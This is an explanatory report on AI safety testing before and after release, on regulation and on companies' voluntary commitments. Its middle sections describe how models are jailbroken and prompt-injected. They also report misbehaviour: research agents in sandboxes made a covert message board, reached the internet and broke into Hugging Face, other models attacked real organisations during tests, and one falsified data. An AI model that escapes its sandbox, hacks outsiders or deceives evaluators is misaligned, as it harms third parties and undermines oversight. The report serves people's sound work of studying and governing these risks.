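# Safety testing of AI models before and after release: mandatory checks, voluntary commitments and public opinion

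## What do pre-market, post-market, mandatory and voluntary testing mean?

Safety testing checks whether an AI model could cause serious harm. It can take place before or after people outside the company begin to use the model. A model is a trained computer system, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can write, answer questions, program and carry out tasks on a computer. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws often define by the amount of computation used in training. Companies run most of the tests, and independent research groups and government institutes run others. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to make some of the checks compulsory.

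Pre-release (or "pre-market") testing means checking a model before a company offers it to customers or the public. Post-release (or "post-market") checks come afterwards and include monitoring, audits, incident reports and withdrawals. A check is mandatory if the law requires it and either penalises a company for skipping it or blocks the release. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal duty to keep.

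### The life of a model

Developers train a model by using computers to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a large file, and anyone with a copy of it and enough computing power can run the model.

A company can start testing a model while it is still being trained. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether the model can do a specified harmful thing, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Red-teaming is less structured, and testers try to make the model misbehave in any way they can find. Several companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

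A company's own staff usually use a model before its public release, so testing timed to that release can miss this period altogether. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 article from a research group that evaluates AI systems, explains that a powerful model can endanger outsiders even before release. Thieves might steal the weights, an employee might misuse the model, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended while working with little human direction. Release testing suits cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the people who use them. METR still considers release testing necessary for AI models, but wants companies to look for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest.

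In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, calls on governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to demand safety guarantees even earlier, before work on a model begins. These guarantees would be much harder to check, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and a regulator would have to rely on forecasts.

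After internal use, a company may release a model to selected customers only, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026. Techzine's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI allow the government to test AI models* recounts that this partial release revived discussion of how fast companies were building and releasing such systems. A limited release blurs the line between "before" and "after" because the model counts as released under the definition above, but most of the public cannot use it. A law that requires tests "before release" therefore has to specify which moment it means.

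When a company releases a model to the public, it normally publishes a system card, also called a model card, which describes the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The company may keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet, or it may let anyone download the weights. After release, the company can watch for misuse, and outside researchers can test the model themselves. If the model causes or nearly causes serious harm, someone can send an incident report to an authority.

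Models also change after release. Developers retrain them or connect them to new tools, and customers may fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples). The Centre for Future Generations points to research in which a few harmful training examples were enough to remove a model's safeguards, for as little as $200. A test result therefore describes only the version tested. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that any licensing scheme faces the difficulty of deciding how big an update must be before the developer has to apply again.

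Withdrawal comes last, and its effect depends on who has the model's weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers can cut off access within minutes. That stops misuse by customers, but METR notes that the weights still exist and could still be stolen. Once copies are circulating, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model after an unintended release, the developer cannot get them back.

### Three questions that people run together

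Whether a test is compulsory is a separate question from when it happens and who carries it out. In the United States, for example, most government testing of frontier models is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. On 5 May 2026 its parent agency, NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements provide for evaluation before a model's public release and further assessment afterwards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated similar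 older agreements, and Tom's Hardware concluded in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major US frontier developer was now taking part voluntarily.

Companies and private evaluators also run voluntary checks. OpenAI tests its own new models before release under its Preparedness Framework. METR and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, have also tested companies' models before release. A company that monitors its customers' use for signs of abuse is running a voluntary check after release.

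Mandatory checks vary just as much. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* groups three American state laws together. California's SB 53 requires transparency from frontier developers, New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports, and Illinois has added third-party audits, in which an outside body rather than the state assesses a company's model or safety practices. In Europe, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents themselves, but the scope of the relevant article is legally uncertain, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

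The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise medical devices that contain AI, such as software that reads scans, before they can be sold. It authorised the first in 1995, and Guha and colleagues put the total at 950 by August 2024. These devices have a narrow, known purpose, which makes them easier to judge than a general-purpose model.

Opinion polls can also mix up the three questions. A forced-choice question makes people pick between two policies instead of saying whether they support one. For example, a pollster can ask people to choose between testing before release and action afterwards, although a single law could require both.

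### How drugs and cars do it

People who argue about AI testing often compare it to one of two older systems. One is US drug regulation, under which no company may sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains that the company does most of the work. It develops the drug, gets the FDA's permission to try it on people, runs the trials and then applies to sell it. The FDA reviews the application and continues to oversee the drug for as long as it is on the market. A company that wants to change the formulation, labelling or dosage strength must first get FDA approval, which is at least a rough answer to the question about updates.

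This system can mistakenly approve a harmful drug. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reports on a study that followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 through 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them had a new safety problem serious enough for official action, typically about four years after approval. There were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and only 3 withdrawals. For cancer drugs that the FDA had approved by a faster route, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52. That share is higher partly because it includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings. Even a demanding review before sale misses safety problems in many drugs, and regulators usually respond by warning about them.

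The opposite error is to keep a useful drug from people who need it. This error is harder to see because safety reports don't include patients who would have benefited from an unapproved drug. From the 1980s into the early 2000s, critics mostly complained that the FDA was too slow. After companies withdrew several prominent drugs for safety reasons in the mid-2000s, critics complained instead that the agency was too quick.

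Cars are regulated in nearly the opposite way. The federal government sets minimum safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles, but it has run compliance tests since 1968. If a car is defective or fails to meet a standard, the manufacturer recalls it and repairs it free of charge. NHTSA counted 997 recalls in 2025, covering more than 29 million vehicles.

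When a manufacturer wrongly certifies its own product, the unsafe product is already on the road, and correcting the problem is slow and incomplete. Congressional Research Service (2017) cites an industry study of recalls between 2013 and 2015, in which owners had 67% of the vehicles repaired in recalls of under 10,000, but only 49% in recalls of more than a million. This is partly because large numbers of owners are hard to trace and spare parts run short. The largest recall involved more than 63 million Takata airbags. Years after it began in 2015, nearly 16 million potentially defective ones were still in place, according to Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Still, the car system is not a failure, since the same report credits federal standards, better vehicle design and more automation with helping to cut the fatality rate by 80% over six decades.

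AI fits neither pattern neatly. A company that hosts its own model can fix it for every user at once, which carmakers generally can't do. But if people have downloaded the weights onto thousands of computers the company doesn't control, a recall would have almost no effect.

Whether to prevent a harm or respond to it afterwards depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, favour prevention where harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for a response, as with an attack on critical infrastructure. But prevention requires someone to predict the harm, and rules based on predictions may cover a lot of harmless activity. Waiting lets a government learn from what actually goes wrong. Developers pay for tests before release and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas when harm occurs, the victims bear the loss first and must then seek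 compensation. Curl and Rozenshtein expect a workable system to need both approaches.

### Four duties of rising strength

"Mandatory testing" can mean different things, depending on what the law requires of a developer. In increasing order of strictness, the developer may have to publish its test results, carry out tests, pass them, or obtain permission before release.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on a duty to publish, which lets outsiders see what a company has done but leaves the company to decide what to do about the results. A developer could disclose an alarming finding and release the model anyway. Pressure to hold back would have to come from customers, investors, journalists or the courts.

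When testing is mandatory, a company cannot choose to skip it. The EU's AI Act requires testing for the most capable models. The law or a regulator then has to define an adequate test, because otherwise a company could comply with a cursory one. A requirement to test does not by itself stop a company from releasing a model that gets bad results.

A law that requires AI models to pass a test must set a threshold that a model can fail to meet. American car safety standards set a minimum performance that every vehicle must reach, but the law does not require manufacturers to run the government's tests. NHTSA says in a notice that the official test procedures govern its own compliance checks, so a carmaker can use other means to make sure its vehicles meet the standard. Such a threshold is difficult to set for AI. A crash test is useful because it imitates real accidents, but Guha and colleagues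 point out that a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate.

The strongest duty is to obtain permission. Under an approval regime, also called licensing, a company may not release a model until an authority agrees. A carmaker that has only a duty to pass can start selling a car it believes meets the standard, and the government must find and prove any fault. A drug company needs approval first, so if the regulator is slow, even a safe drug stays off the market.

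Official names don't reliably show which duty applies. Registration, for example, usually means filing information so that a government can keep track of an activity, but in American pesticide "registration" the government reviews costs and benefits and then approves or refuses the product. Audits can support any of the four duties, since an auditor may verify published claims, run the tests or judge whether a model has passed.

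*Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to seriously consider an approval regime for frontier AI. The US government has so far declined. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. A Hoover Institution analysis notes that the order expressly bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

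## What can tests before release find, and what shows up only afterwards?

Tests before release can show whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing under conditions the testers choose. They reveal much less about how often the model will misbehave across millions of uses, or what it will be able to do once people give it new tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, illustrates both points.

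### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluation begins with a threat. One threat in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it could give such a person meaningful help. The next rating up, "Critical", is for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention.

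The testers then build tasks around whatever they think would hold the attacker back. OpenAI hypothesizes that a novice would struggle most with laboratory work, especially with the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down and with working out why an experiment failed. OpenAI therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory problems. Virologists wrote the 322 questions in one set. Each describes a laboratory situation and lists several statements about it, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

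Next, the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out. They try different prompts and may give the model tools, such as a place to run code. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse risky requests, and a refusal looks like a wrong answer. The company therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. For some tests it uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse.

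The testers compare the results with a threshold. For these four tests, OpenAI based it on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
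| Unpublished laboratory protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The threshold for unwritten know-how is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. Each of the other thresholds is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts reached. The tests are hard even for specialists. The 36 experts who took the virology test averaged 22.1%.

Astra beat the threshold on every test except the one about published protocols, although it passed the know-how test only when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI then decided to treat the model as High. It called this a precaution because two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and studies of whether the model helps people in a real laboratory could still change the conclusion. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level. OpenAI admits that three of those thresholds were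 hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes abilities and doesn't set a test score. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. But some of those flaws may have been in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a new set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

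OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser and the core of a real operating system in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system within 12 hours.

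Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the highest difficulty class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still classified Astra as Critical.

When test results conflict, a company has to use its judgement. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". When Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and pointed out that it depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for that threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

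A threshold matters because of what the company does when a model crosses it. In August, OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

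### How red-teaming works

Evaluators measure what a model can do, while red-teamers often try to get past the safeguards that stop people from using those abilities. Much of the work on Astra concerned jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse.

OpenAI gave its outside testers more access than customers have, so they could see which layer of the defences had blocked an attack and adjust the next one. People wrote some of the attacks, and AI models wrote and revised others automatically. When an attack got through, the testers checked how much forbidden help it unlocked and whether the model still worked well, because an attack that also makes the model incompetent is of little use to a criminal. They sent OpenAI a record of the attack so that its staff could reproduce it and fix the weakness. Staff also reran old attacks on the new model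 to check that earlier fixes still worked.

One part of the automated work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on advanced AI chips. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that could be used to get help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of difficult cyber prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This test covered the model alone, without the extra filters that OpenAI runs around it. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

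Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, measured the effect of retries. It hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent (a model carrying out a task with tools) would read. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios with Astra and 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Red-teamers who find no weakness may have missed one. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some jailbreaks that work across many different requests.

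### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and it never fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true failure rate and *n* is the number of trials. Statisticians commonly look for the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million similar uses a day, that would mean about 30,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

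Apollo Research's tests of Astra were similar to this example. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it did so in none of 20,000 runs. By the same formula, the true rate with that prompt could be as high as 1.5 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. To make its testing more realistic, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI models and had Astra continue them in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, such as extracting a secret key from a running service and using it to read messages without permission. At that rate, a test with only 1,000 tasks would find no such cases about half the time. Even the larger test doesn't fully match real use, because OpenAI's staff use the model differently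 from its customers.

Small changes in a test can greatly change how a model behaves, so a single test may miss harmful behavior. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested Astra on simulated hacking tasks in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as writing harmful code for an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

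Tests also measure a model with the tools it had at the time. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that scaffolding, meaning software and tools built around a model, can add dangerous abilities such as manipulation and hacking. Both customers and the developer can build such software after release. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the system card. OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more capability. Old test results would be even less reliable for models that keep learning while in use.

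Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and testers have found remarks to this effect in the reasoning that models write before answering. A model might then behave better than it would in real use, which would make the results too reassuring, or it might behave worse because it treats the consequences as fake. Apollo Research found such remarks often enough in Astra's reasoning that it did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model either way.

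### Danger before release

In January 2025 METR argued that an AI model can endanger outsiders before its release if someone steals it, staff misuse it or it pursues unintended goals. A model might pursue such goals even during training, before anyone has run a release test. METR compared AI developers with researchers who study dangerous pathogens and must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. Among other measures, it recommended forecasting a model's abilities, testing earlier and monitoring internal use.

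A series of incidents in 2026 tested this argument. The most serious, described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), began in May, when the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI ran the models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but let them install software from a shared internal store. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in the store, and the store gradually became a message board. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet by making the store send requests on its behalf.

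OpenAI had chances to stop this. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

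The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers elsewhere. From 10 July they used exposed passwords and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day.

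The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, and the earliest cases dated from April. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

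The models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented target, and continued after identifying the system as real in its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It had considered in its reasoning whether it was on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was not. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had reported four cases by late September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

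In a similar accident at Meta, a model instructed to hack a fictitious company broke into a real one whose website used the same name, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Meta said that its contractor, Irregular, had wrongly allowed the model to reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

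These cases support METR's central claim. Outsiders suffered break-ins while companies were training or testing their models, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for public release, so a check timed to its release would not have taken place. But the incidents provide no evidence about theft of weights or misuse by staff, which were also part of METR's argument.

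These incidents also complicate METR's advice to test earlier, because the models did their damage during tests. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards, so the test environment has to contain the model. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK institute responded by building controls on when agents can reach the internet and real-time monitoring that can block them. But OpenAI's experience suggests that monitoring helps only if the people who receive a warning understand it and have a reason to stop the work.

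Anthropic regards its own cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This explanation is plausible for the models that had false information about where they were, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued regardless. However, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" in the system card for its 5.1 models.

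### What companies can do after release

After a model's release, its developer can learn from real behaviour. OpenAI checks conversations with Astra for dangerous biology and hacking. A fast filter picks out conversations on these subjects, then a slower reasoning model examines them and blocks high-risk answers. Users who keep trying to get such answers may lose access to some abilities or have their accounts banned. Another monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions when it works with tools, and can pause the conversation if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. This monitor runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface, it can raise an alert but cannot stop the conversation.

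Incident reports let other companies learn from a failure. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic started its review two days later and had identified its first three incidents by the following day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without a search, a duty to report would have achieved little in those cases, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

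Repeat audits can catch changes in a model and mistakes in the original tests. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had originally set up wrongly. It also reran several behaviour tests in slightly updated versions. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked action in 7.3% of runs, compared with 5% in the version OpenAI had reported less than three weeks earlier. A difference of that size is a reason to be cautious about any single percentage.

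A company can also release a model in stages. According to its system card, Anthropic offered one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacked the relevant safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. A set of vetted organisations can use a later version, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has a similar programme for security specialists. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw with ordinary access, and 92% with the specialists' access. Such demonstrations help defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but they would also help attackers, so this approach depends on how well the company vets its users.

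Checks can also loosen in stages. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne creams. A physician might have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after the system issues them for the next 400, and then review only a weekly sample.

Such a scheme would move from checks beforehand to checks afterwards as evidence built up, but the evidence would be modest. By the formula above, the rate of serious errors could still be up to about 3% after 100 patients without one, and up to 0.6% after 500. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams, where a doctor can usually correct a mistake, but they would be far too high for a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

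If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US government directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

Nobody can do the same with weights that the public has downloaded. The developer cannot see how people use their copies, ban a user or force anyone to install a safer version. Filters and monitors that run on a company's servers do not come with the download, and users can remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it. Researchers can still study the model and report incidents, which may help potential victims protect themselves. The last chance to prevent misuse comes before the developer publishes the weights, so testers need to try the model without its safeguards and with further training, as a hostile user would. OpenAI expects open models to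 soon match the abilities used in the Hugging Face break-in.

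## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

The leading AI companies have made three main sets of joint, voluntary promises about safety: eight commitments to the White House in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The largest developers have done much of what they promised in 2023 and 2024, but several published safety reports late, and four have weakened earlier pledges to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous. It is too early to judge whether the Accord's signatories will keep to it, because its first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026.

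### The three promises

The Biden administration secured the first commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight subjects the commitments cover: red-teaming, sharing information about risks, security for model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, public reports on models, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

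Companies promised to red-team every major public release of a new model within the pledge's scope, using independent experts as well as their own staff. They agreed to give significant attention to five areas: weapons (biological, chemical and radiological), hacking, the model's use of tools, its ability to copy itself, and social harms such as discrimination. They also promised to publish the results of their safety evaluations. The commitments do not specify a test result that would stop a release.

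The voluntary commitments were narrow in scope. In July 2023 they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. For the companies that signed in September, they applied only to models more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced model.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 companies, including most of the large American developers, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Zhipu AI in China. The companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during its training. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

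The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. If no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model, which is a stricter promise than any in the 2023 commitments. The companies also agreed to explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders play in assessing their models.

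The commitments allow a company to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. A company may also change its approach as the science develops, provided that it publicly explains why.

Six companies signed the 2026 Accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The document is one page long and asks for four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

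1. Technical and operational controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
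4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor.

The Accord carries no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Its text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers or regulators will adopt the measures later. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, although both companies had made the 2023 and 2024 promises.

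Officials and the signatories met on 3 December to agree on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. The controls must meet minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

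Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it gives "significant attention" to a risk. They may find it harder to learn what the auditor discovers, because under the four layers the findings go to the company's board and do not have to be published. The government has not appointed a common auditor or prescribed a testing method, so two companies could both comply even if one audit is much more thorough than the other. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which may make the audits more consistent.

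### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

The White House commitments are the oldest of these promises and have been checked in the most detail. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

They first had to turn loosely worded pledges into questions with yes-or-no answers. They divided the eight commitments into 30 such questions, called indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. The red-teaming commitment became three:

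| What the company promised | Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| To red-team its models internally | Did it do internal red-teaming? | 7 of 16 |
| To draw on independent experts | Did it do external red-teaming? | 8 of 16 |
| To give significant attention to the five listed areas | Did its red-teaming cover all of them? | 2 of 16 |

A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents contained enough evidence, and 0 if not. OpenAI and Anthropic got full marks for red-teaming. Google met the first two indicators but not the third, which gave it 67% for that commitment.

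Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest until it reached a decision. Many of the disagreements came from the wording of the commitments. Companies had promised to "protect children", for instance, without defining what would count. Meta earned the point for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

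The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence.

Companies did worst on securing model weights. The average in the study's abstract is 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The average in a detailed table is 23%. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which has full marks in the table but is listed among the zeros in the text. Companies also scored low on offering rewards for reporting flaws, averaging 34%.

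The best result was 92%, for identifying AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies got the points because they made no models that produce sound or images and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not prove that a company broke its word, since the company might have done the work without publishing anything. This is especially plausible for the security of model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy each security indicator. Other companies could therefore probably have disclosed more without harm.

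The companies did promise to report publicly. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published adequate safety evaluations. Not publishing them is much closer to a breach, though it might not be one if a company had released no model powerful enough to fall within the pledge.

The scores can also be too generous. The researchers relied on companies' own documents and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Nobody inspected the practices, so a company could earn a point for describing one that it carried out badly.

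Wang and colleagues did not always accept companies' accounts of how they had met the commitments. Meta counted its public releases of material about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for reporting flaws but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic explained itself better, with a web page that matches each commitment to the steps it has taken.

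The study cannot show what effect the promises had, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of similar companies that did not sign. OpenAI, for example, might have scored 83% without promising anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the study stopped collecting evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, outscored every non-member. Membership may have improved their practices, or companies with better practices may have been more likely to join.

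### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to judge because companies had to produce a specific document by a set date. The AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* confirms that the deadline was the French summit in February 2025.

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the 16 original signatories had published a framework by early 2025, although xAI's was only a draft. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its own devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, had published none.

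Four more companies joined the commitments after the Seoul summit. One of them, Magic, had a framework on the early list, and Nvidia published one later. That brought the number of frameworks to twelve by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

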